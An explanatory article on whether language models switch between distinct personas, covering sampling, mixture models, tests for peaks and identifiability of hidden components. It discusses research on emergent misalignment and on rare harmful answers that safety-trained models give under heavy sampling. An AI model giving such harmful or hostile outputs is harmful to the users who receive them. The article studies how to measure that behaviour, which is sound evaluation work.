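# Does a Language Model Switch Between Distinct Personas? What Sampled Output Can and Cannot Show

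## How a language model produces varied answers, and why they may look like several characters

A language model is a computer program that continues text. If someone asks it the same question a hundred times, it will usually give many different answers. Sometimes the answers fall into groups. Most might be patient and helpful, for example, while a few are so hostile that they seem to come from someone else. Researchers use the word persona for the character that a model's text expresses, meaning a coherent set of traits, values and habits. Groups of answers suggest that a model switches between personas, but they can also result from ordinary random variation, the method of scoring the answers, or an unrecorded difference between the conversations. Telling these explanations apart takes some statistics and some knowledge of how the model produces text.

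### From a prompt to an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. Raschka (2026), in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, shows the first step with the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which becomes the five numbers 785, 6722, 315, 9856 and 374. From these the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, which in this example gives nearly all the probability to "Berlin". The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation. The prefix is all the text the model has at a given step: the developer's instructions, the user's question and the answer so far.

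Often more than one token could plausibly come next. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", where both "overcast" and "grey" are likely. The program uses a random number to choose between them. Engineers call this sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors the likelier tokens. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the token's probability is proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token.

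*LLMbench* (2026), a tool for close comparison of model outputs, can run one prompt up to twenty times, or at six temperatures from 0 to 2. Users of commercial models cannot always set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which the company launched in October 2026.

Small differences between answers grow because each new token becomes part of the prefix for all later ones. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where every answer should in theory be the same. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further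 differences followed.

The differences came from rounding error. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how the sums are rounded. When He's team made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical.

Tone can develop in the same way as the eight "New York City" texts, which nobody would call a second character. If chance makes an early sentence sarcastic, that sentence becomes part of the prefix and makes more sarcasm likely. Answers can drift into groups this way even though nothing selected a character before the first word.

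### Base models, post-training and personas

Developers build an AI assistant in two stages, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe in *The Persona Selection Model*. First, they train a base model to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and web forums. To continue a forum quarrel well, the model has to predict how several people write and what each of them wants, so Marks and colleagues compare it to an author with a cast of characters. In the second stage, called post-training, developers adjust the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. In Marks and colleagues' view, post-training mostly refines one of the many characters the base model can already write.

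Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, treat a base model as a population of speakers. A prompt that lists a few traits fits many people, so two runs may add traits that contradict each other. Kang and colleagues argue that this is not an error, because each run has narrowed to a different subset of those people. Post-training reduces this variety, sometimes severely, because it aims at one consistent voice. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), 57 of 100 pairings of a persona with an opinion question produced the same answer in all 50 calls.

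### Mixtures and matters of degree

Statisticians have an exact way to write down the idea of characters taking turns. A mixture model is a distribution built in two steps: first draw a hidden component, then draw the observation from that component. In symbols,

$$p(x) = \sum_k w_k f_k(x),$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the probability of observation $x$ under component $k$, and $w_k$ is the probability of drawing that component. The weights are positive and add up to one. One example in Young (2008), in *An Overview of Mixture Models*, concerns young children at a cognitive task, where each component stands for a strategy that some of the children use.

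An imaginary chatbot gives polite, curt or insulting replies. At the start of each conversation, a hidden random draw selects component A with probability 0.95 or component B with probability 0.05, and the selection stays fixed until the conversation ends.

| Reply | Component A (weight 0.95) | Component B (weight 0.05) | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Curt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
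| Insulting | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The last column follows from the formula. For insults it is 0.95 × 0.00 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03.

A second imaginary chatbot has one trait, irritability, instead of such components. In each conversation, the trait takes any value $t$ between 0 and 1 with equal probability. A reply is insulting with probability $0.06t$, curt with probability $0.22t$ and otherwise polite. Since $t$ averages one half, this chatbot also gives 3% insults, 11% curt replies and 86% polite ones. An observer who collects only one reply per conversation cannot tell the two chatbots apart, no matter how many conversations they sample.

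The two chatbots differ in the mixing distribution, the distribution from which the hidden quantity is drawn. For the first chatbot, that quantity can take only two values. For the second, it can take any value in a continuous range, so an integral replaces the sum. Kang and colleagues use the integral when they describe a base model as a mixture of speakers. A model can therefore be a mixture in the statistical sense without having a short list of characters. The stronger claim is that a model has behavioural modes, meaning distinct ways of behaving that it is either in or not in.

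### Four situations that are easy to confuse

**Different prompts bring out different behaviour.** Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instructed three open models to play 275 roles, among them a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and kept the many roles that produced enough in-character answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that even innocent rewordings of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If someone pools answers to several prompts and finds that they fall into groups, the groups may only reflect differences between the prompts.

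**Separate conversations with one prompt fall into groups.** The observer starts many conversations from exactly the same prefix and still finds that the answers form groups. Of the four situations, this comes closest to what people mean by switching. It is easy to overstate, because answers can also differ between runs without forming groups. *PICon* (2026) tested chatbots with assigned personas by clearing the conversation and asking the same basic questions again. Some chatbots answered much more consistently than others. Always choosing the most likely token did not reliably improve consistency when the questions came in a different order, so part of the inconsistency came from the prefix rather than from sampling.

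**Behaviour changes within one conversation.** Lu and colleagues ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Their models stayed close to the usual Assistant when the subject was coding or writing, and moved away from it in therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to the usual Assistant, but only about 10% of the variation in how much that closeness changed from the previous reply. This fits a model that responds to the latest message better than one that switches persona and stays switched. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) followed some dialogues for about a hundred rounds and found that wording typical of the assigned persona gradually became rarer and the model's ordinary wording returned. Someone who read only the first and last rounds might mistake this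 gradual change for a switch.

**Behaviour varies smoothly.** A model can be blunt or anxious to any degree. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports an experiment in which models played people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD traits, with 50 runs for each level. Observers' ratings averaged 0.35, 15.60 and 20.00, respectively. Although the trait is a matter of degree, the assigned level accounted for about 90% of the variation in the ratings. If the scores were pooled without a record of the assigned levels, they would form clusters because the experimenters had chosen separate levels.

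### Turning answers into data

Researchers have to convert the text into numbers or categories before they can look for groups. The most common method now is the judge score, a rating of each response by another language model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, use it to study emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear in a model after extra training on a narrow bad task. They sample ten responses to each open-ended prompt at temperature 1. The judge rates the behaviour in each response from 0 (the worst) to 100 (fully aligned) and separately rates the response's coherence. A response counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for behaviour and above 50 for coherence.

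Each step of this procedure affects the data. The behaviour score is an average of all the numbers the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, so a 50 could come from a judge split evenly between 20 and 80 or from a response that really is half bad. The cut-off at 30 then divides the responses into two classes whether or not there is a gap in the scores there. The judge that Angell and colleagues used is coarser. It can return only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so its scores cluster at those values whatever the model does.

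Questionnaires are an older method, borrowed from psychology. The model answers questions about itself, and researchers can compare its scores with ratings of how it behaves in conversation. The two can differ on how strong a trait is. In *Stable Personas*, the high-level characters' average self-ratings ranged from 25.80 to 31.30, depending on the model, while observers gave them an average of 20.00.

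A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage, computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can treat these lists as points in space and look for clusters. Lu and colleagues did this with users' messages, using a standard method called k-means. K-means always returns as many clusters as the analyst asks for. This makes it useful for sorting messages, but the clusters alone are not evidence that distinct kinds exist.

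Researchers can also sort answers into categories and count them, but first they have to decide which answers count as the same. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) recommends merging answers that differ only in wording, so that one outcome isn't counted as several. There is no agreed rule for longer texts. For *Beyond One Output* (2026), Reif, Yang and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. One described a batch of stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Those stories would form many groups if sorted by plot but only one if sorted by cast.

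### What an average can hide

Both imaginary chatbots insult the user in 3% of replies. That figure is a fair summary of the irritable chatbot, because its rate never rises above 6% in any conversation. It doesn't describe any conversation with the two-component chatbot, which insults one user in twenty in most replies and never insults the rest. A test of ten conversations would miss component B about 60% of the time.

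Real averages can mislead in a similar way. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers could differ widely in which bad behaviours they showed. Small samples can also mislead. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of them. Either a behavioural mode that the model seldom enters or a small, steady chance of a harmful answer on every draw could produce that jump.

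## What a distinct behavioural mode would be

If models have behavioural modes, each would be a hidden state that affects everything the model writes while the state lasts. Nobody can see such a state by reading answers. An analyst can find a peak, a cluster, a component or a persona in a batch of answers, but none of these is a behavioural mode.

A peak is a value in a distribution that is more common than the values just to either side of it. A cluster is a set of answers that an algorithm has grouped, so it depends on the algorithm as well as the answers. A component is one of the distributions combined in a mixture model, and it may not be visible in the result. A persona depends on what the text means to a reader. A bitter doctor and a bitter mechanic are different personas, though a single state of the model could produce both. As Silverman noted in *On a Test for Multimodality Based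 on Kernel Density Estimates* (1981), researchers often take the number of clusters to be the number of peaks. Two components need not produce two peaks, even in the standard classroom example, though people tend to assume they must.

### Peaks and components

Human height is an example of a distribution with two components but only one peak. Men are taller than women on average, but *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) found that a chart of both together should not have a separate peak for each sex. In US survey data for people in their twenties, men averaged 69.3 inches with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 2.92, and women averaged 64.1 inches with a standard deviation of 2.75. Two normal (bell-shaped) curves with those figures and equal weights add up to one broad hump.

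The reason is a rule that dates back at least to 1904. Take two normal curves with equal weight, the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Their sum has two peaks if and only if

$$|\mu_1 - \mu_2| > 2\sigma.$$

This follows from the shape of a normal curve, which bends downward within one standard deviation of its mean and upward farther out. The sum is symmetric about the midpoint between the two means, so it must have either a peak or a valley there. If the means are less than $2\sigma$ apart, the midpoint lies within $\sigma$ of both, so both curves bend downward there and the sum has a peak. If they are more than $2\sigma$ apart, both curves bend upward at the midpoint, and the sum has a valley there with a peak on each side.

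When the spreads differ a little, the means usually have to differ by slightly more than the sum of the two standard deviations. For heights, that is about 6.1 inches, but the actual difference is 5.2 inches.

When the weights are unequal, the means must be farther apart to produce a second peak. With equal spreads and a 30–70 split, they must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. For a component that accounts for only 5% of conversations, like component B of the imaginary chatbot, the gap must be about 3.6 standard deviations. A rare hostile character could therefore exist but appear only as a slightly thick tail on the distribution of judge scores. These figures are for normal curves. Schilling and colleagues calculated that if heights within each sex followed a certain heavier-tailed curve, a gap of 4.9 inches would be enough for two peaks, though the normal curve fits the survey better.

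Multiple peaks can also appear without multiple components. Suppose a trait $t$ follows a single normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a judge converts it to a score of $100/(1+e^{-3t})$. The formula pushes large positive values of $t$ toward 100 and large negative values toward 0. About 32% of the scores then fall in the bottom fifth of the scale, 32% in the top fifth and only 11% in the middle fifth. The chart has a peak at each end, although no step in the process selects between two kinds of answer.

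### What tests for peaks can establish

A small sample can show two peaks even when the population it comes from has only one. Schilling and colleagues cite a 1914 photograph of 175 students at a Connecticut college, arranged in rows by height. The rows form two clear peaks, although all the students are men. They also cite a 1964 experiment with 12 histograms, each showing 50 random values from a single normal distribution. About eight of the 12 were irregular enough to pass for two-peaked. Researchers who sample 50 answers to a prompt should expect similar false peaks.

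Statisticians have formal tests for this problem. The best known is the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985) introduced in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*. Let $F_n(x)$ be the share of the sample at or below $x$. The analyst looks for the one-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve follows $F_n$ most closely, and the dip is the largest gap that remains. The formula, adapted from *critband* (2026), a paper on software for such tests, is

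$$D = \inf_{G} \, \sup_{x} \, |G(x) - F_n(x)|,$$

with $G$ ranging over every one-peaked distribution. To judge whether $D$ is too large to be chance, the analyst compares it with the dips of random samples from a uniform distribution. In large samples this is the one-peaked shape that most easily passes for something else.

Silverman's test uses smoothing to assess how many peaks a distribution has. The analyst puts a small bell curve of width $h$ on every data point and adds the curves up. A small $h$ gives a jagged curve with many peaks, and a larger $h$ merges them. The critical width for $k$ peaks is the smallest $h$ that leaves at most $k$. If the critical width is large, the distribution probably has more than $k$ peaks. To judge whether it is large enough, the analyst draws new samples from the curve smoothed at that width and checks how much smoothing they need to leave at most $k$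 peaks.

The number of peaks someone counts by eye on a chart depends heavily on the smoothing width $h$. Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2016), in *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass*, reanalyzed the thickness of 485 Mexican stamps from 1872, an issue printed on several types of paper. Roughly halving $h$ raises the number of peaks from four to seven.

Both tests concern only peaks. According to R Documentation's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality*, the dip test's null hypothesis is one peak and the alternative is two or more. Applied to a large enough sample of normal scores with the proportions of the height data, the test should still find one peak, correctly, even though there are two components. A rejection is evidence of a valley in the distribution, but it doesn't show what caused the valley.

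A test's failure to reject a single peak is also weak evidence that there is only one. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues found that the standard dip test is extremely conservative, so it often misses real second peaks. Silverman's test was usually conservative too, but sometimes detected peaks that weren't there. Some statisticians prefer to look for inflection points, where the curve changes the direction it bends, because a component too close to its neighbor to form a peak may still leave a shoulder. This can help identify components, but only if the analyst assumes something about the shape of a single component.

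### Why almost any output is a mixture

Someone who finds only one peak can still claim that the output is a mixture, but that claim is nearly always true, so we learn almost nothing from it.

Suppose a chatbot answers a long series of questions in one conversation, and an observer marks each answer as hostile or not. The series is exchangeable if order makes no difference to its probability, so that one hostile answer followed by two polite ones is exactly as likely as two polite ones followed by a hostile one. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable series of this kind is a mixture. There is a hidden rate $\theta$ of hostile answers and a mixing distribution $\mu$ from which $\theta$ comes, such that any particular series of $n$ answers, $s$ of them hostile, has probability

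$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^s (1-\theta)^{n-s} \, d\mu(\theta).$$

The theorem puts no restriction on $\mu$. If $\mu$ is concentrated at one point, the answers are independent. It can also be concentrated at two points, as for the chatbot with components A and B, or spread over a range, as for the irritable chatbot. The theorem does not support the claim that a model switches between behavioural modes, which means that $\mu$ is concentrated at or very near a few points. The theorem also applies only loosely to real conversations, because they are finite and their answers may not be exchangeable, as when a chatbot gets ruder with every turn.

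A mixture also does not require $\theta$ to be set in advance. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color. Each draw makes its color more likely on the next, so after one red the chance of a second is 2/3. Yet the draws are exchangeable, and every sequence of colors has the same probability as it would if $\theta$ were first drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and each draw were then red with probability $\theta$. Even a very long record of the colors therefore cannot show which procedure produced it. For example, two reds in a row have probability $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$ in the urn and $\int_0^1 \theta^2 \, d\theta = \tfrac13$ in the other procedure.

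If the person adds ten balls each time instead of one, about four urns in five end up more than 90% one color. A chart of the urns' final shares of one color has a peak at each end. If a sarcastic sentence makes further sarcasm more likely, it works in a similar way, so conversations could separate into two lasting groups even though they all began in the same state.

The formula that Kang and colleagues give for a base model is a mixture of the spread-out kind:

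$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz.$$

Here $u$ is the next thing someone says, $c$ is the conversation so far, and $z$ is the state of the speaker, including emotions, beliefs and goals. A short conversation is consistent with many speakers, so $p(z \mid c)$ is broad, and Kang and colleagues' argument doesn't require it to be concentrated on a few values. They warn that if a new trait of the speaker appears during a run, an experimenter who wants to keep it has to add it to the prompt, because neither the earlier text nor the model's activations over that text contain it. In their account, post-training leaves the personality part of $z$ largely independent of the conversation, while other parts, such as goals, still vary.

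### Four accounts of the variety

The simulator view comes from a writer known as Janus, who in 2022 described language models as simulators and the characters they produce as simulacra. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed it in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, mainly with base models in mind. In their terms, a chatbot maintains a "superposition" of simulacra, by which they mean a distribution over all characters consistent with the text so far, rather than settling on one role in advance as an actor would. Each new piece of text narrows the distribution.

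Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a game of twenty questions. The user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks what it was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, so it can't have picked one at the start, though a chatbot could do so by writing it down in hidden notes. Shanahan and colleagues think roles work the same way. They write of an "infinity of characters", which sounds continuous, but add that at any moment only a tiny subset has a probability much above zero. They take no position on whether the model represents the characters internally. Their view is therefore compatible with a model having distinct behavioural modes and with it having none.

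**The persona selection model** of Marks and colleagues treats training as evidence about who the Assistant is. Pre-training gives the model a distribution over personas. If post-training then rewards reply $y$ to request $x$, personas likely to give that reply gain weight:

$$p(z \mid x, y) \propto p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z).$$

Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying that the US had 38 states. A person who uses those names is more likely to live in that century, so one change in $z$ would explain both behaviours.

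The account does not require personas to be discrete. Marks and colleagues deny that the Assistant is one coherent persona in all contexts. They write that training leaves a distribution over Assistant personas, and that chance and context still affect which one appears in a given run. Their updating rule works equally well if $z$ is a point on a continuous scale, although the rival "hypotheses" they list about the Assistant, for example that it is malicious or merely sarcastic, suggest separate alternatives. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter summary, places the changes "roughly within the space of existing personas". The account is therefore compatible with a smooth spread of personalities, and finding two tight groups would not favour it over the other accounts. Marks and colleagues leave open whether some agency outside the persona also steers the text, but that is a separate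 question.

**Traits as matters of degree** are the most fully worked-out alternative, because psychologists have spent decades on the same problem in people. Whole trait theory defines a trait as a distribution of momentary states around a stable level. A quiet person is someone whose talkative moments are rarer, and those moments are part of the trait and not visits from a second personality. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, write this idea as

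$$Y = \tau + s(X) + \varepsilon,$$

where $Y$ is the behaviour, $\tau$ the person's stable level, $s(X)$ the response to the situation $X$, and $\varepsilon$ noise. They cite a study of Reddit users in which 72% to 74% of the variation in traits lay within persons and not between them, although that figure includes measurement noise.

Variation along a single scale could easily pass for a second character in a chatbot. Suppose hostility follows a normal curve with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 15 on a 100-point scale. About one reply in a hundred will then score above 55. Someone who reads only the least and most hostile replies will find a calm assistant and a hostile one, though every reply came from the same curve. Some evidence from inside models also suggests that characters differ by degree. According to Anthropic's *assistant axis*, the direction that separates characters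 most strongly measures how much each one resembles the Assistant, with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other.

Harry and Feng add something closer to behavioural modes. In their design for simulated people, the situation first activates one of a small set of identities, such as parent or employee, and the model then acts it out. In one test, the set consisted of a baseline identity and five others. On all five traits tested, variation across situations was closer to that of real people than it was with fixed personas, though it did not fully match. The program selects among these discrete states according to the situation, which is different from a model switching by chance from exactly the same prefix.

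**Accounts without personas** explain groups of similar replies by local habits of the text. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, began its reply by denying it, and then corrected itself. They attribute the denial to a strong bias toward answering "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. Their best guess is that the model was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, but the bias explains the reply without any such idea. Sorting a hundred such replies by their first word might produce one group that agrees and another that disagrees, without a persona causing either.

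### The argument for switching

The argument from grouped answers to behavioural modes needs five premises:

1. The groups exist in the distribution of answers and not just in the sample.
2. They come from the model and not from differences in the prompts, the scoring or the servers.
3. One hidden cause explains the answers to many unrelated questions.
4. That cause persists through a conversation.
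5. Intermediate states are rare or unstable.

More data can settle the first of these. If a model answers the same prompt ten thousand times, a valley in the distribution of scores that is only an accident of sampling will fill in. Settling the second requires starting every answer from the same prefix and reading the text as well as the scores.

A character differs from a quirk in that it is a hidden cause affecting answers to unrelated questions. The bias toward "No" concerns one type of question, but a hostile character should also show up in recipes and legal advice. The archaic bird names experiment is suggestive because the model's answer about the number of states changed along with the bird names. But that experiment compares a model before and after extra training. To show switching within one model, an analyst would have to find some conversations in which all the 19th-century answers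 appear and others in which none do.

A continuous trait can also have a common cause and persist. An irritable chatbot, for example, can be somewhat irritable about everything, all day. The case for distinct modes rather than a continuous trait therefore depends mostly on the fifth premise. Intermediate states are rare if few conversations are moderately hostile, and unstable if conversations that start out moderately hostile tend to become clearly hostile or clearly friendly.

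Suppose a developer secretly adds an instruction to talk like a pirate to a random half of a chatbot's conversations, and an observer sees only the replies. The replies form two real groups, which would stay separate however much data the observer collected. The pirate style appears across topics, such as taxes and the weather, and lasts for most of the conversation, though it may fade. Few replies mix the two styles. Four of the five premises hold, but the model does not switch by itself, because the developer's random choice determines which style it uses. If the observer could see which conversations had the instruction, they would find one kind of behaviour in each half.

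Assigned personas leave clear traces of this sort. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier was used to identify which of 43 personas a model had been assigned when it wrote a post or comment. It was right 32.6% of the time, 14 times the rate of guessing. An analyst who didn't know about the assignments might think the models had produced those traces on their own. But the result doesn't show that the 43 personas form separate groups, because a classifier can beat guessing even when categories overlap heavily.

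**Refusal as a threshold.** Suppose a model forms an internal estimate $h$ of how harmful a request is, on a scale from 0 to 100, and refuses with probability

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.2(h-50)}}.$$

The model refuses about 12% of the time when $h$ is 40, 50% at 50 and 88% at 60. If a researcher sends one request with $h = 50$ a thousand times, about 500 replies will be refusals and the rest will be full answers, with little in between. These two groups are real and come from the model, since every run had the same prefix. A reader might well describe the replies as the work of a strict assistant and a permissive one taking turns.

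The argument fails to establish a common cause. The estimate applies to only one request, so a refusal to explain lock-picking in one conversation is no evidence of whether the model would answer a borderline question about medicines in another. Within one conversation the two answers might go together, but perhaps only because the first refusal is now part of the prefix, as with the urn. Intermediate states are also easy to find by rewording the request a little at a time. The probability of refusal changes smoothly and can take any value between 0 and 1, even though the texts fall into two kinds.

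If the model's general caution varied from one conversation to the next, refusals of unrelated borderline requests would occur together more often than the requests themselves could explain, even after the researcher kept earlier refusals out of the prefix. That would be evidence of a common cause, but caution might still vary by degree rather than switch between distinct modes. The researcher would therefore also have to count the conversations with intermediate levels of caution.

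## When the components of a mixture can be recovered from samples

Counting the conversations with intermediate levels of caution is hard because a conversation shows only a handful of answers, not the level of caution behind them. An analyst has to infer the mixing distribution from those answers. Sometimes only one mixing distribution fits. In other cases, two very different ones, such as a pair of personas and a continuous trait, produce exactly the same data, so an analyst can't distinguish them by collecting more.

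### Identifiability

A mixture model is identifiable if no two different settings of its weights and components give the same distribution of data. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, ask hypothetically whether someone who knew that distribution exactly could work out the weights and components. Real samples add random error, but if the weights and components can't be determined from the exact distribution, they can't be determined from a sample of any size. Young notes that Karl Pearson raised this problem in 1894, in some of the earliest work on mixtures.

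If an analyst swaps the names of components A and B, along with their weights, the model still describes the same data. This ambiguity is harmless, so statisticians call a model identifiable if its settings are unique up to relabelling. *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (Hulsman, Balsells-Rodas and Magliacane, 2026) still follows this convention. A fitting program can only number the components, so someone has to read the answers and choose a name such as "hostile persona".

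Other ambiguities are serious, including how many components a mixture has. If a judge's scores for a chatbot are spread evenly from 0 to 100, they could come from a single component. They could also come from two personas that each appear half the time, a hostile one with scores spread evenly from 0 to 50 and a friendly one with scores spread evenly from 50 to 100, or from a hundred equally common personas that each cover one point of the scale. The number of components cannot be determined from one score per conversation without some assumption about the shape of a component.

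The components of a mixture can be recovered under the right assumption about their shape. Teicher (1963), in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, proved that all finite mixtures of normal curves are identifiable, and so are all finite mixtures of gamma curves, a family of lopsided curves. This holds even when the mixture has only one peak, so an analyst with enough data on human height could recover the men's and women's curves from the single hump, provided that both are normal.

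The restriction to finite mixtures matters because, as Sapatinas (1995) points out in *Identifiability of Mixtures of Power-Series Distributions and Related Characterizations*, mixtures of normal curves stop being identifiable once the mixing distribution can take any form. For example, a normal curve with mean 0 and variance 2 could be a single component, or it could be a continuous mixture of normal curves with variance 1 whose means follow a normal curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Judge scores that are limited to the range 0 to 100 are also never exactly normal, so an analyst who fits normal curves to them may find components that only compensate for the scores' non-normal shape.

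### The condition of linear independence

Yakowitz and Spragins found the general rule in 1968. Yakowitz (1969), in *A Consistent Estimator for the Identification of Finite Mixtures*, restates it: finite mixtures from a family of distributions are identifiable if and only if the family is linearly independent. This means that for any distributions $F_1, \dots, F_n$ in the family,

$$c_1F_1 + c_2F_2 + \dots + c_nF_n = 0$$

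only when every coefficient $c_i$ is zero. In other words, nobody can build one member of the family by adding and subtracting multiples of the others.

If two different mixtures have the same distribution, subtracting one from the other leaves a combination that equals zero although some of its coefficients do not, so the family is dependent. *Identifiability of Mixtures* (Tallis and Chesson, 1982) gives the less obvious converse. If a family is dependent, some combination of its members equals zero although not all the coefficients do. Moving the terms with negative coefficients to the other side leaves a sum of distributions with positive coefficients on each side. Because every distribution has a total probability of one, the coefficients on the two sides have the same total. Dividing by that total gives two mixtures with different components but the same distribution.

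Normal curves pass this test. Yakowitz lists several other families that pass, including the Poisson and Cauchy distributions, and two that fail, the uniform and the binomial. The evenly spread judge scores are an example of the uniform failure. The binomial failure matters more for experiments on language models, because the binomial distribution describes how many of a fixed number of answers are bad.

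If $F_{10}$, $F_{20}$ and $F_{30}$ are the distributions of a single answer that is bad with probability 10%, 20% and 30%, then $F_{10} - 2F_{20} + F_{30} = 0$. Single answers therefore cannot distinguish an equal mixture of a 10% persona and a 30% persona from a model that always has a 20% chance of giving a bad answer.

### Why one answer per conversation is not enough

The two imaginary chatbots that each insulted users in 3% of replies had this problem. Suppose an observer marks one answer in each conversation as bad or not, and 20% are bad. The model might misbehave on 20% of answers in every conversation. Or it might have two personas: A, which appears in 75% of conversations and misbehaves on 5% of answers, and B, which appears in the other 25% and misbehaves on 65%. That also gives 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.20. The observer can estimate only one number from these marks, the overall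 rate of bad answers, but the two-persona model has three unknowns (two rates and a weight).

*Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) describes the same failure for single yes-or-no outcomes and proposes fixing it by grouping observations that share a component. For a language model, a group could be several answers from one conversation.

Let $p$ be the rate of bad answers in a conversation, and suppose the answers are independent given $p$. The chance that $k$ answers are all bad is then the average of $p^k$ over conversations, which is the $k$th moment of the mixing distribution (the distribution of $p$ across conversations). Sapatinas shows that the chance of any given number of bad answers out of $n$ depends only on the first $n$ moments. Two mixing distributions that share those moments therefore produce the same distribution of counts.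 Ye and Bickel (2021), in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*, state that even with unlimited conversations, $n$ answers in each reveal only the first $n$ moments.

Two answers per conversation are enough to show that the rate of bad answers varies between conversations. If it were always 20%, both answers would be bad in 4% of conversations, but with personas A and B both are bad in 10.75%. Two answers are not enough to identify the personas. A persona with a rate of 11.3% in nine conversations out of ten and another with a rate of 97.9% in the tenth would also give 20% bad answers overall and two bad answers in 10.75% of conversations. An observer could not tell a fairly common persona that misbehaves on most answers from a rarer one that misbehaves on almost all of them. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) calls a collection of settings that give the same results a non-identifiability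 set, and illustrates it with a mixture of two binomials with two trials each.

A model with $K$ personas has $K$ rates and $K-1$ free weights, for a total of $2K-1$ unknowns. Since each answer adds one moment, the observer needs at least $2K-1$ answers per conversation. Teicher proved in the early 1960s that this number is also sufficient, as long as the observer considers only models with $K$ or fewer personas. For example, two personas require three answers, and five require nine.

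### Ruling out every other mixture

The same numbers hold for much richer data. Vandermeulen and Scott (2016), in *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models*, made no assumptions about the components, which could be distributions of judge scores, categories or whole texts. They required only that the observations come in groups, with all observations in a group drawn independently from the same component. With $2m-1$ observations per group, a mixture of $m$ components can be distinguished from every other mixture with $m$ or fewer components. Distinguishing it from finite mixtures with more components as well requires $2m$ observations per group. Both are the smallest group sizes that work for every mixture.

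The extra observation matters because people who doubt that a chatbot has two personas more often propose many personas or a continuous trait than a different pair, and three answers per conversation cannot exclude those alternatives. Vandermeulen and Scott's theorem about $2m$ observations only compares finite mixtures with one another, but for yes-or-no answers a short argument extends the result to continuous traits.

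### Two personas against a continuous trait

A chatbot with a continuous trait can have the same mean rate of misbehaviour (0.20) and the same variance (0.0675) as the chatbot with personas A and B. This happens if its rate in each conversation comes from a beta distribution, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.274 and 1.096. About 45% of its conversations then have a rate below 5%, and about 22% have a rate between 20% and 60%, a range in which the two-persona chatbot has none.

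| Answers per conversation | All bad, two personas | All bad, continuous trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.00% | 20.00% |
| 2 | 10.75% | 10.75% |
| 3 | 6.88% | 7.25% |
| 4 | 4.46% | 5.43% |
| 10 | 0.34% | 2.09% |

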